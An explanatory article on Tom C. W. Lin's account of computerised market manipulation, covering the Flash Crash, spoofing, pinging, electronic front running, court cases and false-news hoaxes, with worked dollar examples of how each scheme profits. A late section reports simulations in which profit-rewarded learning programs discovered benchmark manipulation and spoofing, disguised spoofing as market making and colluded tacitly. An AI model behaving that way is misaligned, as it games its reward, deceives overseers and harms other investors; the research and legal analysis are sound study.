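# Tom C. W. Lin's "The New Market Manipulation": how computerised markets can be rigged and what regulators can do

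## What did Lin argue was new about market manipulation?

Market manipulation is the deliberate distortion of financial market prices, or of the information investors use to work them out, usually for the manipulator's own profit. It is about as old as the stock exchange. *Refining the Doctrine of Market Manipulation for the Modern Electronic Marketplace* (Dolgopolov, 2019) quotes a 17th-century observer who listed traders' "craftiest and most complicated machinations". Computers have since taken over most of the work of trading, which raises the question of whether they have changed the nature of manipulation or only given manipulators better tools.

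Tom C. W. Lin, a law professor at Temple University in Philadelphia, argued in *The New Market Manipulation* (2017) that electronic markets had given rise to a faster and more damaging kind of manipulation, which he called "cybernetic". The article runs to about sixty pages in the *Emory Law Journal* (volume 66, from page 1253). Lin had worked on related subjects for years. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, had praised his 2013 article on algorithmic trading and flash crashes. Temple Law School reported that J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner at one of the two main US market regulators, had borrowed Lin's phrase "cyborg finance" for a lecture at Harvard.

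Lin begins with two events that drew public attention to computerised trading, then describes the marketplace behind them. He sorts manipulation into traditional and new methods and explains why regulators will struggle with the new ones. He closes with three proposals: stricter standards for brokers, exchanges and other intermediaries, better cybersecurity, and index-fund investing for ordinary savers. He expected the article to age, and called it "a dated and daunting work in progress".

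### Order books and fast traders

An exchange today keeps an order book, an electronic list of offers to buy and sell a security, with the price and quantity of each. Suppose the cheapest sellers of a share are offering 300 at $20.02 and another 500 at $20.03. Someone who wants 500 shares at once buys 300 at the first price and 200 at the second, and the cheapest share on offer now costs a cent more than before. A large order therefore moves the price by using up the best offers, and it moves the price further when the book contains few orders. Traders can see much of the book, and a large number of sell orders suggests to them that the price is about to fall. But those orders may be gone a moment later, because traders can cancel their orders at any time before a trade happens.

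Programs place most of these orders. If a pension fund put a very large sell order in the order book all at once, other traders would see it and lower their bids. Its broker therefore uses an algorithm to split the order into small pieces and place them over time. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes this practice as widespread among large investors.

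High-frequency trading firms trade with their own money, automatically and in fractions of a second. According to the sociological study *Material Signals*, they usually make very large numbers of small trades. Much of this activity takes place in five data centres that handle most US share trading, including two in Secaucus and one in Weehawken, New Jersey. One day in December 2016, message traffic in one of the Secaucus buildings reached 10.6 million messages a second. Lin has these buildings in mind when he writes that "Wall Street is an illusion", because the trading floor and the bronze bull are in Manhattan but most of the trading happens elsewhere.

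### The Flash Crash and *Flash Boys*

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US shares lost roughly a trillion dollars in market value and regained most of it within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within a few minutes.

The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, studied the trading records for months and published a joint report that autumn. They traced the crash to one investor's clumsy sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor wanted to protect a holding of shares by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The investor used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

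High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the agencies' figures for the worst moment. In 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all the volume, but added only about 200 contracts to their net holdings. Standing orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million. The two kinds of program could make each other worse. Rapid trading back and forth raised the volume, and an algorithm that sold in proportion to volume would respond by selling more when hardly any buyers were left.

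This account did not involve a manipulator. In April 2015, however, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 37-year-old who traded from a suburban house near Heathrow airport. Miedema and Lynch reported in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* that this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. Lawyers for the CFTC (2015) accused Sarao of adapting an off-the-shelf trading program to keep four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book. The program moved the orders with the price so that they stayed at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. Nearly all of these orders were cancelled. The lawyers said that on the day of the crash Sarao ran the program continuously for more than two hours and put close to $200 million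 of selling pressure on the market. They said he had made over $40 million in total profit from E-mini trading since April 2010.

The arrest made the official account awkward, because the CFTC had helped write the report, which did not mention any such scheme. Its lawyers claimed only an indirect link, saying that Sarao's orders had contributed to an imbalance in the order book, which had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. By their own count he used the program on more than 400 trading days, and only one of those days produced a Flash Crash, so his orders cannot have been enough to cause one. Gandel (2016), in *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn’t Cause the Flash Crash*, sided with Sarao on this point, and one reviewer of Vaughan's book about the case, *Flash Crash*, thought that the truth "will always be unknown".

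Lin discusses both versions, criticises the 2010 report and titles his section on Sarao "The Trillion-Dollar Man". The two versions support different parts of his case. The official one is good evidence that linked machines can turn a single bad order into a market-wide fall without any dishonesty. Only the version in which Sarao was a cause would show that one dishonest trader can bring about such a fall on purpose, and that version is in doubt.

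Lin's other starting point is *Flash Boys*, a book by the financial journalist Michael Lewis published in March 2014. It follows a small group of Wall Street reformers who came to believe that high-frequency firms were using their speed to detect investors' orders and trade ahead of them. Lewis concluded that the US stock market was "rigged". Lin retells the story under Lewis-like headings (the setting, the villains, the heroes, the fallout) and largely accepts its moral. Lewis built the book on interviews with participants, including the reformers. It explains vividly how such a scheme would work, but it is much weaker evidence of how common the practice was or what it cost investors. Lin needs evidence of both to show that the new methods are worse than the old.

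### Traditional and "cybernetic" methods

The traditional list has five entries. The first is cornering and squeezing. A trader corners a market by buying so much of a commodity or security that everyone else must deal on the trader's terms, and squeezes it by forcing short sellers, who must return securities they borrowed and sold, to buy at whatever price the trader asks. Front running is trading ahead of a customer's order, typically as the customer's broker, to profit when the order moves the price. Wash trading is taking both sides of a trade to make a security look more actively traded than it is. In a pump-and-dump, schemers buy a cheap stock, promote it with false or exaggerated claims and sell to the people who believed them. Benchmark distortion is rigging a reference figure on which other contracts depend, such as Libor, an interest rate that banks used to set by reporting their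 own borrowing costs.

Against these Lin sets cybernetic market manipulation. In his own summary of the article he defines it as manipulation that generally uses the electronic communications, information systems and algorithmic platforms of the modern marketplace "to unfairly distort information and prices". He names four common methods:

- pinging, or sending many quick orders to make other traders' machines reveal what they intend to buy or sell;
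- spoofing, or placing orders that one intends to cancel before they trade, as Sarao allegedly did;
- electronic front running, or detecting an order on its way to several exchanges and beating it to the slower ones;
- mass misinformation, or moving prices by spreading bad data, fake news or false filings through electronic media.

Lin argues that these are a distinct and more serious danger because trading and the information behind it have become computerised and connected. When trading was manual, brokers needed minutes or hours to complete a trade, which was too slow for any scheme that depends on submitting and cancelling masses of orders within seconds. Computers made such schemes possible and profitable. Over the same period, news and company information became electronic, and trading programs came to rely on them. Because all these systems are connected, an error can spread to unrelated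 markets and firms if someone corrupts one source of information. Lin expects this to cause sharp, cascading price moves in the short run and a loss of confidence in the markets in the long run.

The short-run harm is hard to dispute. The Flash Crash is a fair illustration of it and of how brief it can be, though an investor who sold at the bottom still lost money. The long-run harm is more speculative, because confidence in markets rises and falls for many reasons, and a price drop that reverses within the hour may have little effect on it.

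Lin also argues that the new schemes do more damage than their predecessors because modern markets are more interconnected and worth more than ever. Only the first reason supports his conclusion, since a richer market raises the stakes for every manipulator, including one who corners a commodity by telephone. Lin classes benchmark distortion as a traditional method, yet Libor set the terms of trillions of dollars of swaps and loans, and people could distort it simply by reporting a false number. That distortion had a far wider reach than anything regulators accused Sarao of, which makes it difficult to accept the abstract's unqualified claim that cybernetic schemes "are more harmful than traditional schemes". The wording in Lin's summary, that they "can be much more impactful", is easier to defend.

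### The hackers' penny stocks

Lin opens the article with a criminal case from the autumn of 2015. US prosecutors charged Gery Shalon, Joshua Samuel Aaron and Ziv Orenstein over the hacking of several banks, brokerages and financial publishers and a stock scheme that used the stolen data. Preet Bharara, then the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, called it "securities fraud on cyber steroids". Lin writes that the hackers made over $100 million, using only their computers to break into private servers and manipulate certain stocks.

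In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Superseding Indictment*, however, prosecutors put the proceeds of the stock schemes at "tens of millions of dollars". The charging documents give $100 million as the minimum that Shalon had hidden in Swiss and other bank accounts out of everything the group earned. Those earnings included money from illegal online casinos and a business that processed card payments for other criminals, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General and Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announce Charges*.

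The men used more than computers. According to the indictment, they and their partners first got hold of nearly all the freely tradable shares of a tiny company, which they had sometimes taken public themselves by merging it into a shell company. They then made prearranged trades to raise the price gradually over several days. They promoted the stock with up to millions of emails a day, along with letters and phone calls, which presented the rising price as a sign of real demand. After days or weeks of this they sold, and the price collapsed. Their mailing list came from the hacking, in which the intruders took contact details and other personal information for over 100 million customers, more than 80 million of them from one bank, which CyberScoop's *Russian man sentenced to 12 years in prison* identifies as JPMorgan Chase. The man in that headline, Andrei Tyurin, pleaded guilty to the hacking,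 and the U.S. Secret Service reported that the judge also ordered him to forfeit $19.2 million.

### Old schemes, new tools

Shalon's scheme was a pump-and-dump with some wash trading. Asia Asset Management's *What is market manipulation?* describes the investment pools of the 1920s, whose members traded a stock among themselves to push up its price and planted favourable news stories about it. Shalon's group did much the same with a better list of people to contact. They reached their victims by email and phone, and the scheme did not depend on fast trading.

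Lin concedes that cybernetic manipulation sometimes uses new technology "to carry out old illicit schemes", and says that at other times the schemes themselves are new. This leaves open how many of his four methods are new. *How Communication Changes Market Manipulation* argues that the basic manipulations have hardly changed since the coffeehouses of 17th-century Amsterdam, although the ways rumours spread and traders bluff do change. On that view, mass misinformation is the old practice of spreading false rumours, but it reaches more people faster.

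It is harder to say whether spoofing is new. The bluff is old, and CFTC lawyers accused Sarao of doing some of it by hand. But no one could have kept half a dozen large orders a few steps ahead of a moving price for hours without a program. Many of the market participants that respond to false orders are now programs too, and they react to the order book according to fixed rules, regardless of who placed the orders. A trader who works out those rules can trigger the reactions at will. This involves more than speed, and seems to be the best reason for Lin's choice of the word "cybernetic".

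Pinging and electronic front running have the strongest claim to be new. Pinging makes sense only where machines respond to one another's orders automatically. Electronic front running shares a name with the broker's old offence, but that offence centred on betraying a customer, whereas the fast firm usually owes the slow investor nothing and has only noticed an order sooner than others did. Both methods are awkward examples of manipulation, because it is less clear than with the other methods that anybody has been deceived. Lin's definition depends on whether a distortion is unfair, and he admits that there is no consensus yet on the larger regulatory questions.

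## How do pinging, spoofing and electronic front running work, and when are they illegal?

Congress banned spoofing in US futures markets in 2010, and a judge has since sentenced a trader to three years in prison for it. Lawyers still disagree about whether pinging and electronic front running break any law. To see how the schemes differ, suppose the best bid for a share, the highest price anyone is offering to pay, is $10.00, and the best offer, the lowest price at which anyone will sell, is $10.02.

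### Spoofing

A trader who wants to sell 1,000 shares offers them at $10.04, a price nobody will pay yet. The trader then posts orders to buy 20,000 shares at $9.99, just below the best bid of $10.00. Other traders' programs treat the sudden increase in buy orders as a sign that the price is about to rise. They raise their bids and buy whatever is on offer at $10.02 and $10.03, and then one of them buys the 1,000 shares at $10.04. The trader cancels the false orders. The sale brings in $10,040, $40 more than it would have at the original best bid.

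That is a generous estimate of the gain, since a patient seller might have found a buyer at $10.02. But a program can repeat the trick thousands of times, and it can reverse the orders to buy at a lower price. The main risk to the trader is that someone sells to the false orders before they are cancelled, which could leave the trader with about $200,000 of unwanted shares. The scheme can also fool only traders who use the order book to predict prices. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, simulated a market that included both these traders and others who ignored the book.

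Michael Coscia, a futures trader, automated this scheme in 2011. According to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia*, his two programs ran for about ten weeks, placed over 450,000 large orders and made about $1.4 million. They cancelled the large orders within milliseconds, for instance after a set time or once someone had filled part of one. The software's designer testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy" and to "pump the market" (Willkie, *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, 2017).

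A jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud. On appeal he argued that the spoofing ban was too vague. The ban depends on what a trader intended when placing an order, and honest traders cancel orders all the time. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). As Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains, the judges accepted that a trader may plan to cancel an order under certain conditions, provided that the order can trade under others and the trader wants it to. Coscia had designed his large orders so that the program would cancel them if they risked being filled.

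Judge Kenneth Ripple also wrote for the court that the people who traded with Coscia "were always harmed by the artificial shift in market price", as quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms conviction for spoofing spree*. In the example, the person harmed is whoever paid $10.04. In August 2025, the same court rejected an argument by three former JPMorgan traders that their false orders had not misrepresented any essential part of a bargain. It held that spoofing is fraud, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* (2025).

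### Does a spoofer need to be fast?

Lin relies heavily on speed to argue that there is a new kind of manipulation. Coscia fits that argument well, but Mingran Wang, a day trader in Fremont, California, does not. In June 2026 the SEC (2026) accused Wang of spoofing over 150 American Depositary Receipts, which are certificates that trade in the United States and represent shares in foreign companies. It alleged that he placed false orders through one brokerage firm to move the price, made the real trades through another, and then cancelled the false orders, gaining more than $1.3 million between October 2021 and November 2024. Wang agreed to a judgment against him, subject to the court's approval, and the Justice Department also filed criminal charges.

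The SEC did not allege that Wang used high-speed trading. He probably didn't need it because, according to the SEC, the securities were thinly traded. When an order book holds few orders, a small false order can move the price, and there are fewer traders who might fill it before the spoofer cancels. In a busy futures market, an order near the best price may trade almost immediately, so a spoofer has to cancel very quickly.

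Speed also affects how much a spoofer can earn. Coscia made slightly more than Wang in about a sixteenth of the time. Speed seems to let spoofers work on a larger scale and in busier markets, but the basic deception works without it. Wang still needed electronic access to many securities, which supports Lin's broader point about computerised markets better than his emphasis on fractions of a second.

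The two cases also rest on different laws. The spoofing ban applied to Coscia is part of the Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and other derivatives. The SEC relied on securities law's general bans on fraud and manipulation in its case against Wang. A share trader can therefore still be liable for spoofing even though the futures statute does not apply.

### Pinging

Pinging, named after sonar, means sending small orders to detect large hidden ones. Suppose a pension fund wants several thousand shares and its algorithm has placed a hidden order to buy at $10.01. Other traders cannot see it, so the best visible bid is still $10.00. A high-frequency firm offers 100 shares at $10.01, and they sell instantly. After this happens twice more, the firm has good reason to think a large buyer is waiting. If an order doesn't sell, the firm cancels it at once and tries another price or another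 security.

Next, the firm buys all 5,000 shares on offer at $10.02. It uses 300 of them to cover the shares it has already sold, at a loss of $3, and offers the other 4,700 at $10.04. The fund's algorithm raises its bid when it cannot get enough shares, so it pays that price, and the firm makes $94 on them. The fund has paid $91 more than if it had bought all 5,000 shares at $10.02. If the fund had stopped buying, the firm would have had to sell the 4,700 shares to someone else.

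Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, described this kind of sequence in a 2013 letter to the CFTC. Scopino's *The (Questionable) Legality of High-Speed "Pinging" and "Front Running"* (2015) quotes the letter and defines pinging as sending out small batches of orders, most of which the firm cancels. Lin's definition overlaps with this one but puts more weight on submitting and cancelling very large numbers of orders. That makes pinging sound like a flood of false orders that moves the price by itself, which is closer to spoofing. A ping for 100 shares hardly moves the price. It reveals something true about another trader, and the cost to that trader comes later, when the firm actually buys shares.

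Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued that some pinging is illegal all the same. The argument concerns futures, so it would apply to the example only if the fund were buying futures contracts instead of shares. It relies on four provisions of the Commodity Exchange Act and one CFTC rule:

- The act forbids transactions that cause exchanges to report prices that are not genuine. Scopino treats a cancelled ping as a false price.
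- It forbids knowingly false or misleading reports about market conditions, and a ping could count as such a report.
- The spoofing ban extends to practices "of the character of" spoofing. Scopino doubts that firms can cancel 70% to 95% of their orders and still say they intended to fill them.
- The act and the CFTC's Rule 180.1 forbid manipulative or deceptive devices. On this theory the ping is a decoy that lures the fund into revealing its plans.

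Scopino thought the last of these was the strongest, because Rule 180.1 is modelled on a securities rule that courts had already applied to similar conduct, such as wash trading. The spoofing theory has looked weaker since Coscia's appeal. A firm that pings wants some of its orders to trade, because those trades reveal the buyer, and the appeals court accepted that orders a trader will cancel only under certain conditions can be lawful. The decoy theory is more convincing, though a firm could reply that its offer was genuine, since anyone could have bought the 100 shares at $10.01 and the fund did.

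Regulators have shown some sympathy for Scopino's view. In settlements with two firms, Bunge and Gelber, the CFTC objected to orders that traders had sent only to probe the market. Canada's investment industry regulator went further in 2013, calling it manipulative and deceptive to enter orders to detect a large buyer or seller and trade ahead of them. But Scopino rejects some criticisms of fast traders, concluding that pinging is neither insider trading nor front running in the legal sense, and that a firm appears to break no law if it predicts large orders only by watching the market.

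### Electronic front running

Now suppose that two exchanges list the share. The first has 1,000 shares on offer at $10.02 and the second has 4,000 at the same price. A fund sends orders to buy all 5,000, and the order for 1,000 arrives first. A high-frequency firm with computers beside both exchanges sees that trade, guesses that a larger order is coming, and reaches the second exchange before it. If the 4,000 shares belong to other sellers, the firm can buy them and offer them again at $10.04. If the firm is the seller, it can cancel its offer and post a new one at $10.04. Either way, the fund pays $80 more if nobody else is offering shares for less.

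In *The New Stock Market*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2015) used an example adapted from *Flash Boys* to study the case where the firm withdraws its own offer. They saw no obvious breach of the federal anti-fraud laws, since the firm is not the fund's broker. They also argued that critics had misjudged who pays for the practice.

Their argument starts with market makers, which post bids and offers all day and earn the spread, the gap between the two prices. A market maker loses money when it trades with someone who knows more than it does. If a fund's research shows that a share is worth $11, anyone who sells to the fund at $10.02 has made a bad trade. A large purchase on one exchange may come from such a buyer, and a market maker that can withdraw its offers on other exchanges in time will lose less. Competition then forces it to pass on the saving through a narrower spread. Without this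 protection, it might quote $9.99 and $10.03 instead of $10.00 and $10.02, and everyone who trades would bear the cost.

On this account, electronic front running benefits small investors and index funds, because they rarely have private information and they gain from the narrower spread. It hurts hedge funds and other investors who trade on research, because it makes their trading harder to conceal. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that fast traders take money from ordinary savers.

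This is only a partial defence of the practice, and Fox and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Investors who trade on research help to make share prices accurate, so a practice that makes research less profitable may make prices less accurate. The race for speed also uses up resources. Virtu Financial, a large high-frequency trading firm, reported spending about $65 million on communications and data processing in 2013. Fox and colleagues could not say whether the practice makes prices more or less accurate overall. That depends on how often people trade on research, on inside information or on fresh announcements that prices do not yet reflect, and nobody had good figures for that.

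Their reasoning also depends on strong competition among the fast firms, and it seems much weaker when a firm buys up other people's offers. Such a firm is not protecting its own prices, so its profit gives it no reason to narrow them. Even then, a real order from the fund moves the price, and nobody has posted a false one. This makes electronic front running the hardest of Lin's four methods to describe as manipulation, whether or not it is fair.

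### Intent, harm and programs that learn

In most manipulation and fraud cases, US law requires scienter, a guilty state of mind, which usually means intent. Coscia's prosecutors found this unusually easy to prove because the man who built the program could tell the jury what it was for. Intent matters even more when all the trades in a scheme are real. If two people each buy a large number of shares just before the market closes and push up the price, regulators may treat one purchase as ordinary business and the other as manipulation because the buyers had different aims.

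There is a good case for judging such trades by harm instead of intent, and treating them as manipulation only if they make the market less efficient and damage its integrity. The law would then treat people who did the same thing alike. Harm is hard to measure, and even specialists cannot yet say whether electronic front running makes prices more or less accurate. But a test based on harm would have the clear advantage that it could apply to a program with no intentions.

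*How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes experiments on this problem involving benchmark distortion, which Lin classes as a traditional method. The benchmark was the average price of all trades, weighted by volume. If people trade 900 shares at $10.00 and a manipulator buys another 100 at $10.10, the average rises to $10.01. The manipulator has overpaid by $10, but if he also holds a contract that pays the benchmark price on 40,000 shares, the extra cent earns him $400.

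Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, first tested this with a manipulator whose rule they wrote themselves. Their simulated market had one security, ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, and ran for 10,000 time steps. Each trader came to the market about 50 times on average and traded one unit at a time. The manipulator's total profit was

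V = T + ψβ

where T is its profit or loss from trading, β is the final benchmark and ψ is the size of its outside contract. The researchers set ψ at 40 units, positive or negative, and let nobody hold more than ten units of the security itself. The manipulator therefore had far more at stake in the benchmark than in its trades. Its rule shifted its prices in whichever direction helped the contract, and it could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 in a market where the security's average value was 100,000. It chose 2,500 in an equilibrium of every market setting they examined, meaning a situation in which no trader could do better by switching strategy.

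In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added manipulators that learned their own strategies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. One program used a deep Q-network, which chooses from a fixed menu of actions after a neural network estimates how much each will eventually earn. The other used deep deterministic policy gradient, in which one network picks an action from a continuous range and another evaluates it. They trained the two programs separately and rewarded both for profit alone.

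Both learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the benchmark, and the contract earned them more than the trading cost. Rauterberg thinks a person who did this on purpose would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation. The other traders in the market were best placed to notice the scheme, but they had no reason to report it because the manipulator was giving them good prices and they gained overall. Outsiders who held the opposite side of the benchmark contract lost money.

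The researchers gave these programs the contract and counted its payoff as part of the reward, and the programs found a way to manipulate without being told to. A firm that trained a program the same way could now foresee the likely result. It might still lack the intent that most manipulation cases require, but an accusation of recklessness would be easier to support.

Other researchers have obtained similar results with spoofing. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled both spoofing and pinging as strategies a program could learn. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a program whose only objective was profit discovered spoofing once it could place and cancel orders. In another experiment, a program learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making.

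Trading programs may also learn to collude. In a simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, they did so without being instructed to. Lillo and Macri (2024) describe the same danger among programs that carry out large trades, and call it tacit collusion because the programs reach a joint strategy without an agreement. Proving a conspiracy would be difficult if the programs never communicated and their owners never met.

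Simulations let researchers set a program's goal and observe what it learns, but they are a poor guide to how often real programs behave this way. Ten traders are far fewer than a real exchange has, and the ordinary traders in the benchmark experiments followed simple rules with a lot of randomness in their prices.

A simulation must also assume how far each trade moves the price, and that assumption can determine the result. Suppose a trade of n shares moves the price by the square root of n cents, and the change lasts. A program that buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by $1.00 and pays, on average, about 50 cents per share more than the starting price. When it sells all 100 together, the price falls by only ten cents, so the program makes about $40. If trades moved the price in proportion to their size, the sale would return the price to its starting point and the profit would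 disappear. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) identifies uneven price effects like these as a possible source of manipulation, and *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) links the manipulation in its simulated market to the square-root rule.

When Dou and Goldstein's work drew attention in late 2023, there was no evidence that trading programs had colluded in real markets, according to Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023). This is only mildly reassuring because, as Rauterberg points out, researchers who study real transactions cannot directly observe the strategies behind them.

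## How much damage can false information do to a computerised market?

Mass misinformation, the last of Lin's four methods, works through the news and data that traders rely on to decide what to buy and sell, whereas pinging, spoofing and electronic front running work through orders. Lin argues that misinformation now lets manipulators distort markets "on an unprecedented scale".

In May 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system, and Avon's shares rose by 20%. The SEC alleged that during the rise a Bulgarian trader sold part of a holding tied to Avon's share price and made about $5,000 in extra profit, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Freezes Profits From Scheme to Manipulate Avon Stock*. That November the SEC (2015) charged a Scottish trader, James Alan Craig, over false tweets from accounts that imitated well-known research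 firms. Two companies' share prices fell sharply, and one fall triggered a trading halt.

Craig's case supports Lin's warning that a single rogue actor can stop trading in a company's shares. The Avon case suggests that a schemer's profit is a poor measure of the harm, since everyone who bought shares at the inflated price overpaid.

### From a false message to a price

Some trading programs react to news without waiting for a person. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet Retreat*, describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tag the words in an article and score each one as good or bad news. A trading program adds up the scores and may sell if the total is low enough, but it cannot call anyone to verify the story. Starting in 2009, at least one software company also offered trading firms a way to feed tweets into their programs.

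People react more slowly than programs, some of which respond only to the falling price. Stop-loss orders, which investors place in advance, also sell automatically if the price drops to a set level. Meanwhile, many traders cancel their bids, so each sale pushes the price down further.

Traders may cancel their orders even if they don't believe a false message. The Fiscal Times' *How One Phony Tweet Caused Market-Wide Chaos* (2013) quotes a gold trader, Paul Sacks, who withdrew all his bids and offers during one hoax because he "wanted to know why something unusual was going on". Sceptics who withdraw their orders while they wait for the facts can therefore make a fall worse. The price recovers when the correction spreads and buyers return.

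### The hacked Associated Press account

The hoax that puzzled Sacks took place on 23 April 2013, when hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), one of the largest news agencies. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, give the times of the tweets to the second, and Wang, Kisling and Lam (2013), in *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*, give the index levels. In New York time, events ran as follows:

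- 1:07:50 p.m.: The hackers posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The S&P 500 stood at about 1,578.
- About 1:08:05: The first high-frequency firms reacted, according to Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex.
- By 1:10: The S&P 500 had fallen to 1,563.03, a drop of 0.95%. The Dow lost 143.5 points at its worst, by the count in Gambini (2015), in *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic*.
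- 1:10:02: An AP reporter tweeted that hackers had got into the account. Four seconds later a White House correspondent wrote from the building's basement that the account seemed hacked.
- 1:13: Prices were roughly back to normal.

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported Syrian president Bashar al-Assad, soon claimed responsibility on Twitter, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Syrian Electronic Army hacks AP; DOW briefly tumbles*.

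At the low point, the companies in the S&P 500 had lost $136 billion in market value. This was a paper loss, because market value is calculated by pricing every share at the latest trade, including shares that nobody sold. Suppose a company has a million shares and investors sell 1,000 of them at $9.90 instead of $10.00. Its market value falls by $100,000, but the sellers are only $100 worse off.

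Accounts differ on who began the selling. Hunsader thought it was people, because the delay was 15 seconds and most trading programs respond within milliseconds. Rogow (2013), in *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, blamed a program that searched the news for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House", though regulators had not found the firm behind it. The delay does not rule this out, since someone might have set a program to wait until other accounts repeated the story. Hunsader agreed that programs joined in once prices began to fall. The evidence is therefore stronger that programs followed prices than that they responded to news. Programs that follow prices would also have joined a panic started by a false radio bulletin.

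Baldauf and Mollner used records from the Toronto Stock Exchange to see how speed affected traders with standing orders. Fast traders cancelled out-of-date bids before anyone could sell to them, so slower traders bought more shares at prices that were already too high. The researchers could identify only brokers, each of which might act for many clients. They estimated that a broker with fast clients gained 79 Canadian cents a second relative to one with slow clients, or about C$110 over the 140 seconds they examined. They valued each trade at the price just before the market learned of the hoax, but slow traders who kept their shares for another three minutes would have recovered most of the loss.

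### Was the hoax manipulation?

The hackers may have had no interest in share prices. A security researcher told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack was revenge for a false report a month earlier that a bodyguard had shot Assad. *Opinion Dynamics and Price Formation* (2014) leaves open whether the hackers meant to destabilise the market. No one is known to have traded on advance knowledge of the tweet.

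Lin defines cybernetic manipulation by its unfair distortion of information and prices and does not require anyone to profit, so his definition can cover the hack. Mitts (2018), in *Short and Distort*, quotes a narrower account from later work by Fox and colleagues, who call manipulation by false statements "a special kind of informed trading", in which the manipulator trades on the knowledge that the statement is false. Hackers who never traded would not be manipulators in this sense.

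The narrower definition is more useful to an investigator, because a manipulator who trades leaves brokerage records, while a political hacker may not have a brokerage account. But Lin's definition is a better guide to the danger, because the market fell as far as it would have if the hackers had bet on the fall, and the threat of losing profits cannot deter hackers who aren't seeking them.

### Does a quick recovery make the harm trivial?

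The economist Tyler Cowen was not too worried about the AP hoax. He argued in the World Economic Forum's *Digital wildfires* that people on social media correct such errors quickly, and that traders would stop overreacting as hoaxes became familiar. Techdirt's *Fake Tweet And Algorithmically Twitchy Financial Markets Lead To Market Swing* suggested that any measure strong enough to prevent such market swings might harm ordinary trading more than the swings do.

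Some investors lost money even though the market recovered. Hunsader told Gandel that nobody "really gets killed" in such crashes "but there are a lot of paper cuts". During the hoax, for example, shares in the bank Citigroup fell from $46.49 to $45.88 and returned to $46.47. An investor whose stop-loss order sold at $45.90 would have had to pay 57 cents a share more to buy back in, a loss of over 1%. Whoever bought those shares gained the same amount. The main immediate harm was therefore an arbitrary transfer from some traders to others, which doesn't show up in a total that nets gains against losses.

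Lin's prediction of lasting damage to confidence is harder to support from this case. The S&P 500 closed about 1% up that day, slightly above its level before the tweet. Better evidence comes from investment websites where companies had secretly paid for favourable articles. *Fake News*, a study of that practice, found that after the SEC publicised the fraud, investors traded less in response to articles on these sites, even honest ones. False information can apparently reduce trust in true information, at least on sites where people know they have been fooled. This effect is much narrower than a loss of confidence in the stock market as a whole.

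### Three later false reports

On 22 May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. One account that posted it posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% but recovered within minutes, once local fire officials had denied the story.

The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* gives the loss as $500 billion, a figure often cited for this case. That looks far too high. The companies in the S&P 500 were worth about $35 trillion, so a fall of 0.3% would have cut their value by roughly $105 billion. A loss of $500 billion would have required a fall of about 1.4%, larger than the one that followed the AP tweet.

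On 9 January 2024 hackers took over the SEC's account on X (formerly Twitter) and falsely announced that the agency had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The price of bitcoin, then about $47,000, rose by more than $1,000 (at least 2%), then fell by more than $2,000 (at least 4%) after the SEC disowned the post.

A much larger swing came on 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. Accounts on X reported that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, had said the president was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs for every country except China, and the television channel CNBC repeated the claim. The S&P 500, which had been down by as much as 4.7% that morning, was soon up by as much as 3.4%. It dropped again when the White House called the report fake news. The claim may not account for the whole swing, because the market was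 already volatile. It may also have been a mistake rather than an attempt to manipulate the market, since it seems to have begun as a garbled version of a television interview.

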